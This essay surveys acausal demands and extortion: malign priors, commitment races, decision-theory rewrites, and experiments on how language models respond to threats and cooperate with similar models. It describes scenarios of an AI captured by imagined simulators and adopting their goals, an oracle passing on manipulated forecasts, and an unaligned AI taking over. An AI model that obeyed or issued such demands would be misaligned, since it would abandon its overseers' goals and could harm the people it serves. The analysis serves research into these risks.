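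An honest explanation must therefore use some bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. Wyeth imagines a universe called Adversaria whose inhabitants simulate other worlds to influence them. They would simulate only decision-makers, so an explanation that begins with Adversaria already implies most of this information. But it must also specify Adversaria's own laws of physics, and Wyeth isn't sure which explanation is shorter.

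A reviewer of Xu's post makes a similar point with a fable. Seven wizards summon a godlike intelligence to save their world. It learns how the world works, but can't explain why it is this being rather than a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. Its best explanation is that somebody is simulating the world from its point of view so that it will reach this conclusion. It therefore sets out to do what the simulators want. The reviewer argues that any powerful AI could make the same mistake if it favours simple explanations, frames them in terms of its own observations, and can work out what other universes are like.

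Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of computing power, and contain people who care very much about influencing other universes. The target has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Adversaria's explanation also loses weight each time an important decision passes without intervention, though Wyeth thinks this may happen too slowly to keep it from having some influence for many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

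Two commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a better decision theory would help. One suggested that an agent could refuse to do what the simulators want, because they would simulate it only if it were going to comply. The other answered that an agent needs a picture of its situation before it can apply any decision theory. If the prior supplies that picture, the simulators' influence looks to the agent like ordinary facts about the world. Refusing might work for an agent whose picture includes the simulators and their reasons, but it can't work for a person who receives only a forecast and doesn't know that simulators have affected it.

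### How remote the danger is

Christiano doubted that designers should spend much effort on problems of this kind. On the page *Modeling distant superintelligences*, he replied to a related worry, that an AI might imagine a hostile superintelligence in enough detail to effectively run it, allowing it to escape. He thought this would matter only if AI development on Earth was so slow that speculating about aliens had become a much better route to a powerful AI than ordinary research. He also expected any system with enough computing power for this to think about how it should think. The outcome would then depend on whether it judged its own weaknesses accurately, which designers have to ensure anyway. And he worried that raising strange, poorly supported dangers would make people less willing to consider better-supported ones that also sound strange.

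The answer on the Arbital page was that some AIs might be very capable but deliberately limited to a fraction of their abilities. An unlimited hostile mind inside such an AI could be dangerous even if it was smaller than the AI. This answer doesn't show that a capable AI would fail to notice its own weaknesses, but noticing them may not be enough for Matolcsi's oracle. It knows that simulators are influencing its forecast, and it reports the forecast anyway because it was built only to forecast.

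Matolcsi agrees that this probably won't matter in the near future, since there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to rely on. Nobody can run the universal prior. Current AI systems are mostly language models trained on large amounts of text, and their behaviour has to be studied by experiment.

### How language models respond to threats

Researchers have tested how language models respond to threats and whether they cooperate with agents like themselves. None of these experiments tests how an agent with real power responds to an acausal demand.

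In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues studied a way to make threats less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose somebody threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the market. If the owner's AI agent cares as much about preventing the threatener from burning $100 as it does about preventing the advertisements, the threatener can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, only the threatener is hurt.

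The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. Each scenario also has a version in which the threat is to burn the money, and one in which the threat is pointless, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, answered each scenario 20 times.

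In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, perhaps because people in the models' training text rarely make threats that don't matter to the target. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the responses more varied and stop the models from giving in to pointless threats. The rates in the main experiment therefore don't show how the models would behave without these instructions. But the preliminary tests suggest that some models were reacting to the form of a threat without considering how much it mattered to them.

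Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods made its responses to money-burning threats closely match its usual responses to real ones. The first trained the model on examples. The second had it detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat, and respond to the translation without seeing the original. The translation method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

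A surrogate goal wouldn't prevent an acausal demander from capturing a world, because the agent gives in as often as before. It could spare the copies some suffering if the demander knew about the goal and believed it was genuine. The models in this study are also old, since the researchers ran the training in April 2024, two years before they published the results.

### Whether language models cooperate with their own kind

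An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do may respond to acausal demands differently from one that doesn't. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of reasoning by having nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model was told how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave ten responses at each level.

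When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. When the researchers gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They began to cooperate every time at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose.

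The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. Another model checked each explanation for 17 possible justifications and found that maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model. As the score rose, more explanations included the argument that a similar player would make the same choice, up to 96 per cent of them. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect, as a CDT agent would.

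Many of the models were easily persuaded that they had something in common with the other player. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how anybody plays. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that such a score was meaningless, but when it reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. In the main experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A model that accepts a link to another agent on such weak evidence might also accept, without good reason, that a distant demander is simulating it. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers supplied the score, whereas the target of an acausal demand has to work out the connection itself.

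In earlier work, researchers asked models directly about decision theory. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Kundu and colleagues, this work was the first to show that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. However, a model might act differently from how it answers when something depends on its choice.

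## Whether naive agents would correct themselves in time

An agent clever enough to infer an acausal demand may also be clever enough to notice that giving in is a mistake, and to change how it makes decisions. It stays captured only if it gives in before it notices this and can't reverse the commitment, so the order in which it learns things matters.

### The period of exposure

An agent learns that it may be simulated. Later it becomes able to model demanders, that is, to work out what they want and what they would do to get it. At some point it also settles its decision theory, adopting a way of responding to threats that it will keep.

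A naive agent is vulnerable to acausal demands only if it can model the demanders before it settles on a sound decision theory. If it has no policy of refusing, it may work out what is being demanded, apply whatever theory it has at the time, and obey. An agent that permanently adopts a bad theory, such as CDT, remains vulnerable.

Humanity has gone through these stages in a fairly safe order so far. Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003 and Dai published UDT in 2009, while Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth could yet model a demander well enough to be worth threatening. But humans haven't settled on a decision theory. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he knows of no specific approach that seems better.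 Agents can also be exposed to imaginary demanders before they are exposed to real ones, because modelling demanders badly takes less skill than modelling them well.

Thinking faster doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose that in each year of exposure, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of giving in irreversibly and a 4 per cent chance of settling on a sound theory. Its chance of giving in first is then about one in five. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster might get through the whole period in days, but if both events come sooner by the same factor, that chance stays the same.

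Some ways of giving in are easier to undo than others. A civilization that gives a tenth of its industry to the demander for a century and then changes its mind has lost what it gave in that century. An AI that obeys by replacing its own goal with the demander's, as in Arbital's example, won't correct the mistake later, because it will no longer want to.

### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

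Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one might expect a naive agent that can edit its own code to choose a better one. Soares and Fallenstein tested this idea on a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite its code before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change. The rewrite will cause both of them to cooperate, and the agent will get 2 instead of 1.

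Suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another after it has been copied. Its goals are the same, but it can no longer cause the copy to cooperate by changing its own code, and it gains 1 by defecting whatever the copy does. CDT therefore recommends leaving the code alone. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* says that a CDT agent would overwrite its code in advance so as to take one box, but would take both if it faced the boxes without having done so. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a CDT agent would write. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, and both if the predictor examined only the original agent. The rewrite therefore covers only predictions that the original agent can still affect.

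FDT doesn't seem to have this dividing line. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent would never want to replace its theory on fair problems, where an agent's results depend only on what it would choose.

### Demanders who looked before the rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus against a share-trading program. The virus will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. Like the earlier blackmailer who threatened to publish damaging information, he predicts perfectly and acts only if he foresees payment.

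Suppose he reads the program's code after it has had a chance to rewrite itself. The program can see that its new code will cause his prediction. Code that pays will cost it $100 million, but he will leave it alone if its code refuses, so it rewrites itself to refuse.

Now suppose he copied the code before the program had this chance, and will use the copy to predict what the program does. A CDT program reasons that it can no longer affect his prediction. Binding itself to refuse would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million if he is going to release the virus, and would gain it nothing if he isn't. So it doesn't rewrite itself. He foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT program certain to face the virus would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the refusal in it. A program that recognized that its copied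 code would reason the same way would rewrite itself, and he would foresee that too.

For a CDT agent, every acausal demander is like the blackmailer with the old code, whatever the date. The demander receives nothing from the target's world, so nothing the target does can cause its prediction to change. The rewrite protects a CDT agent from blackmailers in its own world, but not from distant ones.

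There is an exception if the agent thinks it may be the demander's test copy. Rewriting itself could then cause the demander to lose interest, but the agent has reason to do so only if it cares about the copies the demander would otherwise have made.

### The race to commit

An agent could try to protect itself by committing to refuse as early as possible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why this is both tempting and dangerous. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not about how a situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other then does best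 to swerve.

Being first in this sense means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, regardless of when either does so, so agents in separate worlds can race each other. A target might think about a demander long enough to discover that the demander has bound itself to punish every refusal. If the target cares only about consequences and hasn't yet committed itself, it will then give in. A target can avoid this by committing to refuse before it has thought that far, but it then has to choose its commitment while it still knows very little.

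In Kokotajlo's example of what can go wrong, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each commits to punishing anyone who bullies it. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can give very different divisions. Suppose the AIs have 100 units to divide and the first can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the first and 67 to the second. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, their claims add up to 117, and each has bound itself to punish the other.

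Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

### Whether updatelessness ends the race

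An updateless agent doesn't need to make separate commitments, but Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is a way of entering the race.

Martín Soto makes a fuller case in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An updateless agent still has to decide how much its actions should depend on what it later learns about other agents. Drivers face the same tradeoff in DiGiovanni's account of Chicken, because responding to other drivers' commitments lets those drivers exploit them, while ignoring the commitments risks a crash. Soto argues that no rule resolves this tradeoff for every agent, because the right choice depends on the agent's starting beliefs.

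Suppose that if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first wins 10 and the second loses 10. If both swerve, neither gains or loses, and if both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. Committing to go straight is better than committing to swerve if the other driver is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. Two updateless agents that each start out 95 per cent confident that the other will swerve will both commit to going straight, and they will crash.

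Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but objected that the past self has to choose those responses using its own beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose responses that clash.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent takes into account whatever it works out by thinking, but is updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would have no reason to rush into a commitment before thinking. Soto doubted that all powerful agents would adopt this compromise, since some might expect to gain by exploiting those that did. The compromise also seems poorly suited to acausal demands, because a target learns of them by thinking. If an agent worked out that a demander exists and will punish refusal, it would take this as given and might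 obey.

A young agent may also choose its policy before it has thought of simulators. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its starting beliefs to include that possibility and then reconsider its policy. This would help a species that had settled its decision theory before discovering the simulation argument. Soto thinks this approach can help identify safer partial commitments, but that the trade-off remains.

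### Not thinking about distant minds

An agent could avoid learning of a demander's commitments by not thinking about demanders until it is ready. Arbital recommends this for the first advanced AI, and says no known task would require an AI of limited scope to think about distant superintelligences. But designers would have to suppress a motive that a capable AI would tend to acquire in pursuing its goals, and keep it from asking natural questions, such as whether alien civilizations explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens.

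*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) illustrates the defence with a story set in 2050. People with a friendly superintelligence simulate alternative histories, and in some of them they find an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI knows that somebody may be watching, and warns them that even if they switch it off, a similar AI elsewhere will simulate and torture them unless they make paperclips. They check its code, find that it would carry out the threat, and give in. To defend themselves, they should have committed to refusing before they looked.

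The essay originally claimed that this makes commitment races easy to avoid, because an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it doesn't simulate the other side first. Within days, its author had doubts. An agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to work. It might also make an exception to its refusal, giving in only to demanders that committed themselves without foreseeing the exception, since the exception can't have encouraged them. A demander that commits blindly may therefore still win.

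The author still thought that the proposal could limit the damage when two sides commit blindly and their claims overlap slightly. Suppose each side takes half of a pie, having committed to let the other keep at most 49 per cent. Each has also committed to destroy another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share is below 51 per cent. The two sides retaliate against each other's retaliation until each has 47 per cent, but they would destroy much more if their claims overlapped more.

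A curious species would probably find it hard to keep to this defence. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of working out an acausal demand in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did. A ban might not help, since Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's argument drew attention to it. People also need to know something about acausal demands to know which thoughts to avoid. A civilization could more plausibly study bargaining in general while leaving particular demanders until later.

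### Putting off binding decisions

Another defence is to think freely but postpone anything irreversible. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposed that people commit now to rewarding AIs that spare humanity. In the discussion under it, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recommended that they commit only to considering the idea carefully once humanity had survived the arrival of advanced AI, and to carrying it out if it still seemed good. He thought acausal trade could be very frightening and wanted to avoid unnecessarily strong commitments.

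Dai doubted that people could do anything today that would bind their later selves. Matolcsi worried that his future self, no longer in danger, would decide that ten planets was too much to give up. Dai compared him to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the money on them.

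Dai's point came up in a discussion of people who make an offer, but it also applies to targets. A species that can't bind its later selves can't commit them to obeying a demander, so later generations can stop complying. The species loses this protection if it builds a machine that can bind itself and puts that machine in charge.

Delay is also simpler than a refusal policy, because the agent doesn't have to tell threats from offers or estimate how many demanders would punish it regardless. But a demander can set a deadline, as Matolcsi does, and an agent that always delays would lose his offer. If a demander threatens to punish delay, an agent that delays is in the same position as one that refuses.

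The agent also has to decide when to settle on a decision theory. Settling early shortens its exposure but may make a mistake permanent. Dai opposes building UDT into AIs because they might never give it up if UDT's own standards favor keeping it.

### Whether intelligence brings good decision theory

These defences matter less if any agent clever enough to model a demander will also reason well about its demands. In the same discussion, Matolcsi found other commenters strangely confident that the first AI to take over would follow UDT. He thought it had a decent chance of following something like CDT, which he considered common among humans. Such an AI might eventually lose a great deal to other demanders, but humanity could make its offer first.

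Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, saying that people's natural responses to threats show that few of them follow CDT. The experiments on unfair offers partly support him, though people resist less when they can't hope to change the other side's behaviour. He also thought that fooling a young superintelligence would be very hard. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that an AI that wants as many resources as possible would have to be "kind of insane" to be swayed by the number of simulations alone, since others could then take everything it had. He therefore expected it to have a more sensible decision theory.

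Kokotajlo considers a similar argument about commitment races. An AI foolish enough to commit itself just because others might do so first would presumably fall for other bad arguments for acting hastily, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

Soto gives a reason to doubt that intelligence solves the problem. An AI that becomes more intelligent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks avoiding conflict is more like playing the copy. As all the players become more intelligent, they find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other.

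Greenblatt's argument is strongest for agents that have had to deal with cheats. An agent that could easily be talked out of its resources would probably have lost them before it became powerful enough to interest a distant demander. But a CDT agent could survive cheats by rewriting itself as Arbital describes. It would then refuse local blackmailers who had studied its new code, and take one box from local predictors, but it could still obey an acausal demander. An agent's skill in local dealings is therefore only weak evidence that it would resist acausal demands.

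Whether a naive agent would correct itself in time may depend on how it treats its decision theory. Some people have abandoned CDT because they found its recommendations unacceptable, without first losing money by following it. An agent that treats CDT as an opinion could change its mind in the same way. An agent that judges every proposed change by its causal effects would reject the correction it needs, however intelligent it was.

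## When making acausal demands pays

Exploiting a population of naive agents is worthwhile only if the demander gains more than it gives up. It uses resources only in its own world, where it has to run the copies and punish those that refuse. The gain is in a world it will never see, so it can't check whether anybody obeyed.

### What a demander has to want

Even a demander that values paperclips wherever they are could instead make them itself out of the matter it would have used for simulations. A demand is therefore worthwhile only if it produces more paperclips elsewhere than the demander could have made at home with that matter.

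The demander also needs a suitable decision theory. Running copies of the target has no causal effect on the target's world. The target obeys because of what it expects demanders to do, and it forms that expectation on its own. For a demander that follows CDT, the simulations are therefore a waste of computing power, unless it suspects that its target is simulating it in turn. A demander that follows EDT or UDT can treat its own decision as linked to what distant targets predict about agents like it. So CDT agents can obey acausal demands but seldom have a reason to make them.

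Matolcsi is unusual in having written down both why he wants a deal and how much he would give for it. He makes an offer rather than a threat, but a similar calculation determines whether it is worthwhile. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he would cut the AI's ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would give it two planets if it killed everybody but kept their minds running on a computer, and ten on top of the full reward if it improved the Earth in ways he later approved of. He wants the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, but he admits that it is a bad one for anyone who simply wants as much happiness as possible, since people could have filled those ten planets with joy.

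Soares doubts that such a demander would have the resources to fulfill its offer. Suppose humanity will survive only if 75 fair coin tosses all come up heads. There would then be about 4 × 10²² failures for each success, and the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers even if they traded away everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad. He adds that the relevant survivors could include civilizations whose histories split from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

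A demander that relies on threats is less constrained by its wealth, since it has to follow through only on targets that refuse.

### The break-even share

Suppose a demander faces a large group of targets that it can't tell apart. A share *d* of them are naive and will obey, and the rest will refuse. For each target, the demander spends *s* on simulating enough copies to make the target think it is probably one of them. If the copies refuse, the demander spends a further *k* on punishing them. Each captured target is worth *G* to the demander, after allowing for the chance that no such original exists. *s*, *k* and *G* are measured in the same unit, such as paperclips.

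On average the demander gains *d* × *G* per target and spends *s* + (1 − *d*) × *k*. The demand therefore pays when

*d* × *G* > *s* + (1 − *d*) × *k*,

which is the same as

*d* > (*s* + *k*) / (*G* + *k*).

Suppose a captured target is worth 100 units of resources, simulating a target takes 1 and punishing a refuser takes 4. The demander then comes out ahead only if *d*, the naive share of targets, is above 5/104, or about 4.8 per cent. With 1,000 targets of whom 50 are naive, the demander gains 5,000 and uses 1,000 on simulation and 3,800 on punishment, for a net gain of 200. With only 40 naive targets, it loses 840.

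| Case | Gain (*G*) | Simulation (*s*) | Punishment (*k*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Punishment is free | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Punishment costs ten times as much | 100 | 1 | 40 | 29% |
| Simulation costs twenty times as much | 100 | 20 | 4 | 23% |
| Captured targets are worth a hundred times as much | 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.05% |

*G* is the most uncertain of these quantities. A civilization's whole future might be worth vastly more than the resources needed to simulate its most important decision, in which case making demands would be worthwhile even if only a tiny share of targets were naive. But *G* is lower the more doubtful it is that the simulated targets resemble any real ones.

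The same condition appears in research on fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers an attacker who nets *G* from each viable victim and loses *C* on each of the others. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of viable victims is above *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the loss. An acausal demander with the figures above nets 99 from each naive target and loses 5 on each refuser, so Herley's formula also gives 5/104.

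*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes three ratios that determine whether extortion works. The first is the threatener's possible gain divided by its possible loss. If Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and would lose $500 by carrying out her threat, the ratio is 2, so she would make money on average by threatening random strangers if more than a third of them gave in. The second ratio compares the victim's loss from giving in with its additional loss from refusing, and the third compares the harm to the victim with the loss to the threatener. The essay suggests that all three have to favour the threatener. It adds that carrying out a bigger threat usually means a bigger loss for the threatener, which limits the size of the threats it wants to make. This limit is weak for a simulator, which can make a copy suffer more without using more computing power.

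### Telling naive targets from the rest

A demander can test its targets and make demands only of those that pass. Suppose a rough test passes 90 per cent of naive targets and 10 per cent of the others. If 1 per cent of all targets are naive, about 8 per cent of those that pass will be. That is above the break-even share of 4.8 per cent, so the demander can gain from a population it would otherwise have left alone, provided the test uses few resources. If only one target in a thousand is naive, less than 1 per cent of those that pass will be, and the demander needs a better test.

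Herley shows how quickly an attacker's prospects worsen as viable targets become rarer. In one example, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker can tell viable from non-viable targets 90 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of the population is viable, he does best to attack about 25 per cent of everyone, which reaches 82 per cent of the viable targets. If only 1 per cent is viable, he does best to attack 1.6 per cent of everyone, which reaches 34 per cent of the viable targets. Making viable targets ten times rarer reduces the number he reaches by a factor of about 24.

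Rarity also makes victims hard to identify. An attacker needs many examples of successful attacks to build an accurate test for victims, but he can't find enough victims without already having such a test. He may also overestimate his return. Herley describes an attacker who thinks victims are ten times as common and five times as valuable as they are, and that he can recognize them 99 per cent of the time when the true figure is 90. He expects a return almost 7,000 times larger than the one he gets.

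A scammer who makes these mistakes finds out that he is losing money, but an acausal demander never learns whether any original obeyed, so it could keep running unprofitable simulations forever. It can watch its copies, though, so it could start with a single test copy and make the others only if that one gave in. If the test copy takes 0.01 units of resources, the rest of the simulation takes 1, and a captured target is worth 100, this is profitable whenever more than about one target in 10,000 is naive. With this method, the demander also no longer needs to punish the refusers it finds.

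This method works only if the original would decide the same way as its test copy. A demander that knows only roughly what its targets are like can test a typical member of some class of civilizations, but that class may include both naive agents and agents that refuse. The method also works poorly on agents that decide randomly.

Scammers have an easier way of sorting their targets, according to Herley. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with fraud. Sending the first email takes almost no work, but corresponding with people who reply takes a lot. An absurd story discourages sceptics from replying, so the scammer spends his time on the most gullible. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a response to Herley's paper, objects that he has no data on which emails succeed.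 Inexperienced scammers may send most of the emails that mention Nigeria and earn very little from them.

Most people who hear of acausal demands find them absurd, but a demander can't save much effort by letting skeptics screen themselves out, as it could if it were sending emails. It has to simulate a target before it can see whether the target takes the idea seriously, so the best it can do is end the simulation as soon as the simulated copy loses interest.

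Limited funds make an attacker more cautious still. If each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before he finds a victim, even if each victim brings in enough to make the attacks profitable on average. A demander that wants as many paperclips as possible on average could accept this risk, but one that needs to succeed at least once would look for safer targets.

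### Why carry out the punishment

The formula assumes that the demander punishes refusers, but once a copy has refused, punishing it may gain the demander nothing. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's basilisk in a 2014 statement that appears in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. The future AI would use up resources on the punishment without changing what people had already done. A demander in another universe is in the same position, and targets who realize this have no reason to fear it.

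Yudkowsky didn't think this argument settled the matter, because it relies on causal decision theory. The same reasoning implies that rational players always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and many people who reject that conclusion have proposed other theories. Under most of them, carrying out a threat can make sense if the target's decision depended on whether the threatener would carry it out.

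He also pointed out that the demanding AI would rather be believed than spend resources on carrying out the punishment, so only a target that knew it extremely well could rule out a bluff. Two AIs that both wanted to cooperate might learn that much about each other, but a potential victim has no reason to, since its knowledge would only give the demander an incentive to follow through.

A commenter on the guide asked why the AI couldn't reason that torture slightly increases the chance that people will cooperate. Going by the break-even figures, it could if punishment raised obedience enough. Suppose that 10 per cent of targets would obey a demander that really punishes refusers, and a smaller share would obey one that only seems likely to. The demander loses 4 for each refuser it punishes, so punishing the other 90 per cent loses it 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per target. Each percentage point of additional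 obedience gains it 1 per target, so punishing is worthwhile if it raises obedience by more than 3.6 points. If the loss from each punishment were a hundred times smaller, the threshold would fall to 0.036 points.

The commenter is right that a small effect on the target can make a demand worthwhile, but there has to be some effect. A target that only vaguely imagines demanders will believe and do the same things whether or not they punish anyone, so a demander gains nothing by creating copies of such a target or punishing them. Only naive agents that are good at modelling other minds could give a demander a reason to act.

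The usual way to make a threat credible is to commit to it beforehand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions several methods, such as carrying out part of the threat at once. Potential victims do something similar when they publicly promise never to pay, as the United States does with ransom demands from terrorists, so that giving in would damage their credibility. These methods work only if the other side can see them. An acausal demander can't show its targets anything, so it has to hope they will work out that an agent like it would have committed to its threat.

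The demander could still bind itself by changing its own code. This might be worthwhile for an EDT or UDT demander, since it can regard distant targets as responding to the kind of agent it is. A CDT demander wouldn't do this, for the same reason that a CDT target doesn't rewrite itself to resist distant threats.

A commitment to punish is easier to believe when the punishment uses few resources. An AI that had to give up a galaxy to punish a refuser would have a strong incentive to find an excuse not to. If the punishment took only a few seconds of computing time, a weak commitment or a slight taste for revenge would be enough to make the AI carry it out. Switching a copy off even saves computing power, although that frightens only targets that want to go on existing.

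An updateless demander may have a reason not to threaten anybody. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an agent reasoning before it knows whether it will be a threatener or a victim. If its decision is closely linked to those of the agents that might threaten it, choosing to extort means that it will also face extortion. Extortion tends to destroy more than it transfers, so the agent does better on average with a policy against it, and may keep to this policy even after learning that it could profit from extortion.

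This argument gives naive agents little protection. An updateless demander could adopt a policy of never threatening agents that reason as it does and still threaten CDT agents, since it was never at risk of being one. It would refrain from threatening CDT agents only if it thought that demanders in general didn't distinguish between the two groups.

### Rival demanders

Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they give up little by believing and the possible reward is infinite. According to the many-gods objection, a different god might punish the conduct Pascal recommended, and his argument gives no reason to prefer one god to the other. Acausal demands raise the same difficulty, because a civilization that can imagine a simulator who punishes it for not making paperclips can also imagine one who punishes it for making them.

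Suppose ten rivals make incompatible demands and naive targets choose among them at random. Each demander then expects to gain 10 from each naive target instead of 100, and the break-even share rises from 4.8 per cent to about 36 per cent. This assumes that each demander punishes only the targets that obey nobody. If it also punishes those that obey a rival, it needs 4.8 per cent of all targets to obey it, so about 48 per cent have to be naive. With a hundred rivals, each demander gains only 1 on average from a naive target, which only offsets the resources used to simulate it, so even a wholly naive population yields no net gain.

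Competition also gives naive targets less reason to obey. In the earlier paperclip example, a target loses 10 units by obeying, a copy that refuses loses 50, and the demander runs nine copies of each original. If ten demanders each run nine copies, a target could be the original or any of 90 copies, and only nine of those copies belong to the demander that wants paperclips. Making paperclips then saves the target 50 × 9/91, or about 5 units on average, which is less than the 10 it loses. Even a target that takes the copies' existence for granted will therefore refuse. It would obey with four equal demanders but not with five.

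Each demander could respond by running more copies or threatening something worse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a threat auction and considers it especially dangerous, because a target can't satisfy everyone and some threateners may carry out their threats. The essay tentatively concludes that such auctions don't work very well. As threats multiply, a target loses more by giving in to all of them, and a general policy of refusing becomes more attractive.

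Rival demands don't always cancel out. If a thousand simulators wanted paperclips for every one that hated them, a naive civilization would make paperclips. The many-gods objection is strongest when the target has no idea which goals are common, and it weakens as the target learns more about which minds exist. That knowledge also makes the target more useful to real demanders, so the agents for whom rival demands cancel most completely may be those that no demander would have targeted anyway.

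The ten rivals could also agree on a single demand, with a tenth of what each target hands over going to each rival's goal, and share the work of simulating and punishing. Each would then spend 0.1 on simulating a target and 0.4 on punishing a refuser, and gain 10 from a naive target, so the break-even share would fall back to 4.8 per cent. However, they would have to agree without ever being in contact, and each would prefer that the others did the simulating and punishing.

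### Better uses for the resources

A profitable demand can still be a poor investment. With the starting figures and a naive population of 10 per cent, the demander spends 4.6 units per target and gains 10, a little over two units for each unit spent. If it could gain three units for each unit spent on trade with distant civilizations, it would put its resources into trade first. It would prefer the demand only if more than about 13 per cent of its targets were naive. It might also make the demand if it ran out of good trades.

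Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that simulation is an inefficient way to deal with distant agents in any case. In his essay *Acausal Normalcy*, quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he argues that two civilizations can reach agreement far more efficiently by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other. He also argues that a civilization does better to produce what distant civilizations in general would value than to bargain with them one at a time. Together, civilizations could agree on norms and enforce them by refusing certain kinds of trade.

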